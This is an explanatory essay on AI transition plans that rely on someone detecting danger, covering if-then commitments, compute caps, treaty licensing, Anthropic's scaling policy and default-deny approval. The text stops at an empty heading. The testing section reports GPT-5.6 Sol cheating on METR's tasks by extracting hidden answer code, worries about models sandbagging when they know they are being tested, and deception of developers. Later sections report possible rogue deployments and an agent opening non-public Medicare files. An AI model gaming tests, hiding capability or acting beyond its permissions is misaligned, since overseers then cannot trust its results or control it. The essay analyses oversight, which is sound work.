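# Designing AI transition plans that hold when dangerous progress goes undetected

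## Why dangerous AI progress can go unnoticed

A transition plan is a published proposal for how the world should move from today's artificial intelligence to much more capable AI, or stop short of it. Most plans concern superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) groups the possible courses into four: an internationally coordinated halt, a national project in which the United States races to build superintelligence first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a new proposal from six authors, two of whom had worked on the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. They expect the development of superintelligence to take about a year and want to stretch it over many years, perhaps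 a decade.

Many plans depend on someone noticing danger and then acting. An if-then plan, for example, imposes a safeguard only once someone has observed a stated sign of danger, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous skill. This avoids imposing safeguards before there is a reason to, but it makes the plan depend on danger detection, which means noticing that an AI system or project has reached a dangerous capability. The detection also has to be fast enough. The detection lag is the time between a dangerous step and the moment somebody able to respond has learned of it and acted. If harm arrives within that time, even a good safeguard comes too late. Compliance monitoring is easier, because an inspector can count the chips in a building to tell whether the owner is keeping a rule, without knowing what any model can do.

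### Four plans that limit development itself

Four published plans restrict AI development directly. Together they include licensing, safety guarantees, fixed limits on computation, research bans and controls built into chips.

The first is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, inspect AI chips and forbid some research. These restrictions would last until AI development can go on without catastrophic risk, which could take decades.

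*A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a plan for policymakers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan starts with national laws and institutions, then adds international bodies to keep rivalry from undoing those laws, and ends with developing the science needed to build advanced AI that stays under human control.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that nobody should build AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that developers should make powerful but controllable tools instead. It proposes hard caps on computation, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety guarantees that developers must give before they build.

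In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and six colleagues (2025), most of them independent researchers, try to work out what chip modifications, tracking and law a pause would require. They do not assume that the political will for a pause exists.

### Computation as a yardstick

All four plans depend on one measurable quantity, training computation. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts repeatedly so that the system scores better at its task. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training computation is the total number of arithmetic steps, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOPS is a measure of speed, in operations per second. A cluster of chips that runs at 10^20 FLOPS without idling performs 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. MIRI's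 *Summary* of its draft treaty puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

Chips differ in speed, so rules about hardware need a common unit too. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that many.

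Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, which let developers reach the same capability with less computation. This algorithmic progress is the main reason that training computation, measured in FLOP, is only a proxy for danger, which cannot be measured directly. A system can become dangerous without the right people knowing because a test understates the danger, a company uses the system internally before outsiders hear of it, the whole project is secret, or better methods let smaller training runs produce dangerous systems.

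### Tests that show too little

The best-known attempt to measure general AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance falls to one half.

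When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In a March note on its method, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. The resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. Near the top of such a scale, there are too few hard tasks left for a model to fail, so a large gain in real ability can look like a small one.

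METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour notice applies to the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information, puts the best models' horizon at about one human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, a test whose longest tasks are four times the best model's current horizon will need replacing in about seven months.

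Models also interfere with the measurement by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, which is a concern because this kind of measurement might one day trigger a safeguard.

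Cheating inflates a model's score, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make it seem less dangerous than it is, because it might behave better or perform worse than it would in real use. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and judged it unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), that judgment was based partly on an AI review of the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist raised METR's confidence in the results. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. According to a machine-written digest by PulseAugur, one of METR's disagreements with Anthropic was the concern that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment.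 This is evidence that evaluators are worried, not that a model has concealed a dangerous skill.

There is a serious case that tests instead overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models manage far shorter tasks in messy real work than the charts suggest. METR's own November results partly fit this. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Naam may well be right about the average, but in an if-then plan, an overestimate triggers a safeguard early, which has some drawbacks, while an underestimate means that nobody acts. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that a test for dangerous skills covers only the failures somebody thought to test for.

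### Capability that outsiders learn of late

Even a good test is useful only if testers can access the model. Companies use new systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them, if they release them at all. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that some companies already had their next generation of systems while the public debated the current one.

The clearest recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration. Anthropic completed training runs for three of them between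 July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though anyone who looked only at public models could still make that argument.

AI may already have passed one such trigger unnoticed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it published a risk report on this in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the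 August report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. This could happen without anyone lying, because the speed-up was hard to estimate and close to the threshold, and the people who could see the uncertainty were inside the company or under an agreement with it.

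Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He also conceded that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. Both points seem fair, and together they mean that a regulator without METR's access has to trust the conclusion with little evidence to check.

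Company staff can also be late to notice dangerous progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Two cases from 2026 show how long companies can take to find or report what their own AI agents have done. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models that went back to April. These cases don't show that a gain in capability went undetected, and a company might notice a leap in its best model much sooner than one bad action among a great many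 ordinary ones.

### Projects that someone hides

Anthropic's unreleased models show that several large training runs can finish before the public hears about them. The models were not a covert project, which is AI development hidden from the authorities meant to oversee it, because Anthropic was free to train them and chose to show METR its data.

There is no well-documented public case of a covert project at the frontier of AI, but this is only weak evidence that none has existed, because such a case becomes public only when the concealment fails. Developers have also had little reason to hide their projects, since where large training runs are legal, a developer who wants secrecy can simply say nothing. A ban or treaty would give someone a motive to conceal a whole data centre. The record so far is therefore a poor guide to how often people would cheat under the plans described above.

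Scher and colleagues make assurance against secret projects a key aim of their treaty. They would combine supply-chain records, power consumption, state intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They are confident in this approach because frontier training currently takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. They regard a standoff based on threats of sabotage as stable only while states can see a good deal of each other's AI projects, which states probably can today, though it is hard to predict whether that will last.

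### Methods that lower the bar

Algorithmic progress can make dangerous capabilities easier to reach even if no developer trains a larger model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reaching a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that better methods halve this requirement every year. After three years it would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth as much. An overseer who watches only for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not notice the change.

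The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability is falling, though the exact rate is uncertain. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues class DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025, when the frontier had moved well past GPT-4, and estimate that they took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. By those estimates, each took at most half of GPT-4's computation. They also acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so it is uncertain both how much computation such capabilities would take now and how fast that amount will fall.

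In a more recent case at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research. An overseer who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the acceleration. However, the 1.9 figure measures growth in benchmark scores at one company and cannot be converted directly into a reduction in the FLOP needed for a given capability.

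Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators run broad capability tests and adjust the computation limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. This is sensible, but it works only for models the regulators can test. If a company finds a much more efficient method and keeps it secret, the limit stays the same until the method leaks or a rival rediscovers it. Meanwhile, anyone who has the method, including a covert project, needs fewer chips than the overseers are looking for.

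## Finding where a plan depends on seeing danger

A secret improvement in training methods can make a computation limit useless without anyone breaking a rule. Weak points like this are easy to miss when reading a plan as a whole, because plans mostly describe what people will do once they know about a danger. It helps to take the plan one clause at a time, where a clause is any sentence that requires, permits or forbids something, and to ask five questions about it:

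1. What must someone observe before the clause has any effect?
2. Who must observe it, and do they have the access they need and a reason to report what they find?
3. How soon must they observe it and act?
4. What happens if they miss it?
5. Can anyone reverse a wrong answer?

The answer to the last question often depends on which mistake a company makes. A company that wrongly decides a model is dangerous can lift the extra safeguards a month later. But if it wrongly decides the model is harmless and publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can't get them back. Holden Karnofsky points out in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

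### Three kinds of clause

The answer to the first question sorts clauses into three kinds.

A detection clause takes effect only when someone notices danger. If-then plans consist mostly of such clauses, and so does the standoff based on threats of sabotage. According to Barnett and Scher, that standoff requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe the projects.

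Monitoring clauses require checking only whether parties comply, not whether AI is becoming dangerous. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

Prevention clauses make the forbidden act physically impossible, or at least very slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one example, a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group can run a finished model for users, but it can't efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

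| Clause | What someone must observe | If they miss it | Can anyone reverse the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards once a model can help a novice build a weapon | The model's real ability | The model runs without the safeguards | Not once the weights have leaked |
| No training above 10^24 FLOP | The computation each run uses | Someone may train a forbidden model | Perhaps, if nobody has copied the model |
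| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Where the chips are | Someone may train models out of sight | Usually, if inspectors find the chips before anyone uses them |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the hardware is intact | The chips may join a large run | Usually, if inspectors find the change before the run ends |

Some clauses are harder to place, such as the restriction Scher and colleagues proposed on research that advances towards superintelligence, because somebody has to judge which research does. A plan made mostly of monitoring clauses can also have a detection clause hidden in it. For example, officials must judge when it is safe to lift the treaty's restrictions, and they will know to lower the FLOP limits only if they notice that small training runs have become more dangerous.

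### Why counting chips is easier than judging capability

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start locating chips immediately if governments gave them access. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

Judging a foreign model is much harder. The inspectors would have to know that they hadn't been given a weaker substitute, and both sides would need to protect their secrets during the test. The test would also have to measure what it is meant to measure. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last problem could remain even if engineers solved the other two, because the science of testing models is still young.

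Monitoring clauses also tend to give inspectors more time. A developer has to gather chips before training a model, and train the model before anyone can misuse it. An inspector who finds a hidden store of chips several months late may still be in time to prevent misuse, while a tester who is equally late may be examining a model that thousands of people already use.

Inspectors who know where chips are still need to observe what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its work, so that inspectors can check it and confirm that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. They consider this difficult. One way to check the register is to repeat some of the declared work, but that requires a computing centre that both countries trust. They also say most of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use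 them.

Inspectors also have to find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. As developers get better at spreading a training run across many sites, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could do the work of one large data centre, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too. If a plan replaces a detection clause with a monitoring clause, people no longer need to recognise a dangerous model, but they do need to find nearly all the chips and notice when better methods have made the limit too high.

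### How far AI advances during the lag

For any detection clause, the third question has a numerical answer. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every D months and has the value C when a model reaches the danger point. After t months there have been t/D doublings, so the measure has risen to C × 2^(t/D). If nobody responds until the detection lag is over, then

growth during the lag = 2^(detection lag / doubling time)

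METR's 50% time horizon is a convenient measure here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

| Detection lag | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
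| 12 months | 8 times | about 17 times |

For example, if models became dangerous at a horizon of one work week, a response a year late would face models with a horizon of eight work weeks on the slower estimate and about 17 on the faster one.

Task length is only a proxy for danger. A model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous, and METR's tasks show little about biology or persuasion. The formula also assumes steady growth. If AI systems speed up AI research, the doubling time will shrink during the lag and the formula will underestimate growth.

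The lag is usually longer than the time a test takes. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs one month to run and interpret the tests, and needs two more months to put the safeguards in place. A model that becomes dangerous just after a round of tests then goes six months without the safeguards, which is long enough for 2.8-fold growth at a four-month doubling time.

Planners can allow for this by acting early. Karnofsky recommends a buffer: triggering the safeguard when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. Setting the trigger at half the dangerous level covers a lag of one doubling time, or about four months. This only works if testers can tell how near the danger is. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training. In a 2024 review of its compliance, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain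 to establish that buffer, because its methods couldn't predict capabilities with enough confidence.

### The case for if-then plans

If-then plans have advantages despite this dependence on detection. In Karnofsky's basic version, the developer also promises to delay a model if its safeguards aren't ready. Developers whose models lack the capability have to do little more than test them.

This lets people who disagree about the risk support the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support it because it should soon lead to strong safeguards. Someone who thinks they are decades away, or will never come, can support it because it should require almost nothing in the meantime. That person would have no such reason to support a ban on large training runs. With the commitment, testers also know what to look for and security teams have a date to plan for.

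Some evidence suggests that this works. Announcing its latest major policy revision, Anthropic (2026) says that its commitments led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It introduced these and other safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023.

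The bargain depends on both people accepting the same evidence when it arrives. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but says this mostly didn't happen, because the evidence was too ambiguous. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing such commitments in 2020 might have promised to pause once AI showed signs of deceiving its developers. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. Triggers are easy to choose with hindsight, but people do seem to become less alarmed by a warning sign as they get closer to it.

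Other critics object to waiting at all. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* endorses the if-then commitments that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended in the journal *Science*. Someone replying to it asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so people who think the danger is huge and close may never find the framework cautious enough.

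### Auditing Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case for the five questions because the company has documented both the rules and its trouble following them. The current framework dates from February 2026 and has had small revisions since.

Anthropic has to observe whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. One threshold concerns AI that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Another concerns help with biological weapons, where Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

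The observers are mostly Anthropic's own staff. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. As written in February, the policy required outside review only if Anthropic judged that the assessment covered a "highly capable" model and that the public version left out a lot of important information. Since April, a trust that helps govern the company has also been able to request a review. Williams and Freund also report that the earlier policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because crossing one could bring large costs or even a pause. Anthropic acknowledges this problem.

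Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. When it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significant extra risk, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days begin with that decision, so Anthropic could take four months to recognise the risk and still meet the deadline.

If Anthropic doesn't notice that a model has crossed a threshold, nothing else in the policy starts the stronger safeguards. This matters more if the model's weights are stolen, because Anthropic can restrict access to a model on its own servers but can't recover stolen weights.

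### When the danger is seen and the plan still fails

All five questions concern detection, but a plan can also fail after someone has seen the danger. Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain that there was always an exception. The original one covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

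The February 2026 version dropped the general pledge. For highly capable models, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Suppose Anthropic's tests work perfectly and show that a new model is highly capable. The company lacks adequate safeguards, and a rival with weak safeguards is a few months behind. Neither situation in which the policy requires a delay applies, so development can continue even though the tests detected the danger in time.

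Anthropic says it made the change because a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. It also doubts that it could meet the strictest requirements by itself, citing the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments, though he accepts that it was easy to think they were binding. Many outsiders did, and according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many of them believe that Anthropic broke its word.

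A voluntary if-then clause depends on what competitors do as well as on tests. An auditor should therefore ask a sixth question about every detection clause: what would the person who sees the danger lose by acting, and can anyone else make them act?

Anthropic can still choose to stop. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. The company described the delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a detection clause triggered by the company's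 own opinion.

Another of the November measures depends much less on detection. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The rule applies whether or not anyone has seen signs of danger, and an evaluator with access to the company's records could check compliance by comparing dates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. Careful evaluation takes longer than 14 days. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October, for example, drew on 11 weeks of access.

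## Licensing that refuses unless approval is given

Anthropic's 14-day wait ends even if nobody has finished evaluating the model. Default-deny licensing instead forbids an activity until someone with authority has expressly approved it, so if the evaluators are late or can't agree, the developer keeps waiting.

The principle comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They argued that when a system wrongly shuts someone out, that person complains and an administrator fixes the problem, but when it wrongly lets someone in, the mistake can go unnoticed because everything seems to work. This makes the principle attractive for a transition plan that can't rely on anyone noticing danger.

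The United States adopted the same principle for drugs in two steps. A 1938 law made manufacturers apply before selling a new drug. If the government didn't object in time, normally within 60 days, they could start selling it, even if nobody had read the application. Since 1962, they have had to wait for the government to approve the application.

### How a licence differs from weaker rules

*The AI Regulator's Toolbox* defines licensing as a requirement that an organisation get official permission before it trains or deploys a model above some threshold. Other kinds of rule let a large training run go ahead if officials do nothing. Under a registration rule, the developer enters the run in a government database and begins. Under a notification rule, it tells the authorities by some deadline, which may fall after the run. If the law relies on penalties, the developer decides for itself whether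 to proceed and is penalised if someone later proves that it caused harm or broke a rule.

Some people prefer penalties to licensing because nobody has to judge a model in advance. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) discusses a bill, which the governor later vetoed, that would have let developers certify that they could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. Weil objected that a developer who made a reasonable mistake would have broken no rule. He wanted strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took every required precaution.

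He also recognised that a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. He proposed compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses. The damages still depend on someone noticing the near miss. Compulsory insurance is closer to a licence, because a developer couldn't deploy a hazardous system until an insurer agreed to cover it.

### One licence from application to approval

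The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains one of the most detailed licensing procedures. Under its Article IV, a run in the treaty's middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, goes through these steps:

1. Before the run starts, the country reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency's staff don't get enough access to the data, they can refuse the run for that reason alone.
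2. Inspectors representing the United States and China go to the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on a permitted list.
3. Both countries' inspectors approve the run in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes.
4. During training, the developer may make small changes that the agency approved in advance, and it reports each one. The agency can ask for copies of the model at any stage.
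5. If the agency sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or a whole class of runs.

The permitted-techniques list applies the same default to methods. A new method isn't permitted until someone adds it to the list, so nobody has to name a dangerous method before it is invented, as a list of forbidden techniques would require. The list also helps inspectors catch forbidden research, since an unfamiliar method in a training run is evidence that someone has been developing one. However, the list applies only to runs large enough to need approval, and it doesn't cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting. Whoever adds a technique also has to judge whether it is safe.

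The agency can make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. Some exceptions create a presumption that the agency will approve a medium-sized run. Others can allow runs above the treaty's upper limit, under the agency's supervision. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

Article II also covers developers who never apply, by presuming that any AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. Enforcers therefore need to show only that the run was too large and unauthorised, which is a matter of compliance monitoring. They don't have to prove what the developer intended or what the model can do. The presumption would be harsh on someone who broke the limit by accident, but hobbyists are unlikely to do so, because reaching even the lower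 limit set by Scher and colleagues would take 16 H100s about a week.

Even this treaty doesn't always default to the stricter limits. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can tighten the limits immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto, so the looser limits return if they disagree about whether a new danger is real.

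A sister draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead treats 30 days without a response as approval. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, and countries can appeal against excessive delays. This protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it has the same weakness as the 1938 drug law, because a backlog or a lost file could let a dangerous run through. Article IV sets the inspectors no deadline, so the same failure would leave the developer waiting.

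### Who decides which licence a system needs

Other plans divide AI into tiers and require approval only in some of them. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the organisation behind *A Narrow Path*, describes separate licences for training, compute and applications. Developers need a training licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, and must submit plans for reducing risk and shutting systems down. Data centres above 10^17 FLOPS, or about 100 H100-equivalents, need a compute licence, which requires them to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone building an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, but gets it automatically if the application adds no significant capability.

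*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, lists the same two licensing thresholds for *A Narrow Path*, along with a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP.

The tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* depend mainly on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these needs only registration before training, but approval before deployment. One strong in all three needs approval of its safety and security plan before training starts. The proposal forbids training above a fixed amount of computation.

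| Plan | When training needs approval | Where someone must judge capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | In the middle band of computation | When granting exceptions and choosing permitted techniques |
| ControlAI | Above 10^25 FLOP | When deciding whether an application adds significant capability |
| Keep the Future Human | When the system will be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | When assigning the system to a tier |

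The last column shows where the plan can again depend on detecting danger. In Keep the Future Human, the developer or regulator has to predict how strong a system will be before it is trained. Scher and colleagues say nobody can do this with confidence, which is why they use computation instead. A developer that sincerely expects a system to be strong in only two respects registers the run and begins training without approval. If tests later show that the system is strong in all three, the training that needed approval is already over. Under Aguirre's separate rule that developers must register all runs above 10^25 FLOP, regulators would know about the run, but the rule wouldn't stop it.

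ControlAI's automatic approvals have a similar weakness, because someone must notice that a modification has made a model much more capable before they know the application needs a full review. A planner could avoid this by automatically approving only changes on a fixed list, such as a new user interface.

### When refusal is the better default

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much a clean test result should reassure a regulator. Suppose developers apply for licences for 10,000 systems, and 1% of those systems would cause a catastrophe if approved. A test flags 80% of the dangerous systems and clears 90% of the safe ones.

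| | Dangerous systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 9,900 |
| The test raises an alarm | 80 | 990 |
| The test finds nothing | 20 | 8,910 |

Of the 8,930 systems with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, or about 0.22%. Let p be this probability, L the loss from approving a dangerous system and B the benefit from approving a safe one. On average, refusing a system with a clean result is better if

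p × L > (1 − p) × B, or L / B > (1 − p) / p

Here the right-hand side is 8,910 / 20, or about 445. The regulator should refuse even systems that pass the test if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 445 times the benefit of a safe system.

If the test catches only 20% of dangerous systems, 80 of the 100 dangerous systems get a clean result. The probability of danger after a clean result rises to about 0.89%, and the break-even ratio falls to about 111. The ratio would be 99 with no test, so a clean result from such a poor test is barely better than having no test.

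Risks also add up over many licences. If a regulator approves 100 systems after clean test results, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 20% with the better test and about 59% with the poorer one.

Whether a ratio of 445 is high depends on the loss people have in mind. If the worst outcome is a cyberattack that costs a few times what the model is worth, the regulator should approve. If it is human extinction, the loss is many thousands of times the benefit of getting one more model this year, and the regulator should clearly refuse. People also disagree about the 1% chance that a system is dangerous. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would get a break-even ratio of about 4.5 million after a clean result from the better test.

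A regulator could in principle do this calculation for every application. The default matters when the regulator hasn't done it because the test is late, the staff are busy or the result is unclear. If applications are approved unless the regulator objects, an untested system goes ahead with the full 1% risk.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law on general-purpose models, but it doesn't make developers wait for permission to train them. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but an official has to find a reason to use these powers.

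New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under the Act, developers still decide whether to train or release a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closer to default-deny licensing. It would create a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill requires developers to join the programme and hand over information, but does not require them to pass a test. It also applies only to deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous system and keep it.

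The US government has gained some influence over releases without a licensing law. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model falls within the scheme. Within a few weeks, the government had used this voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. An informal arrangement like this can slow a company that wants good relations with the government, but the government can't use it to refuse a developer who never asks.

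*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested licensing the deployment of the most advanced models, and possibly their development, because voluntary standards seemed unlikely to be enough. More recently, an article in Just Security proposed that governments license training runs above set amounts of computation, using the concentrated chip supply chain for leverage.

### Delay and foreign rivals

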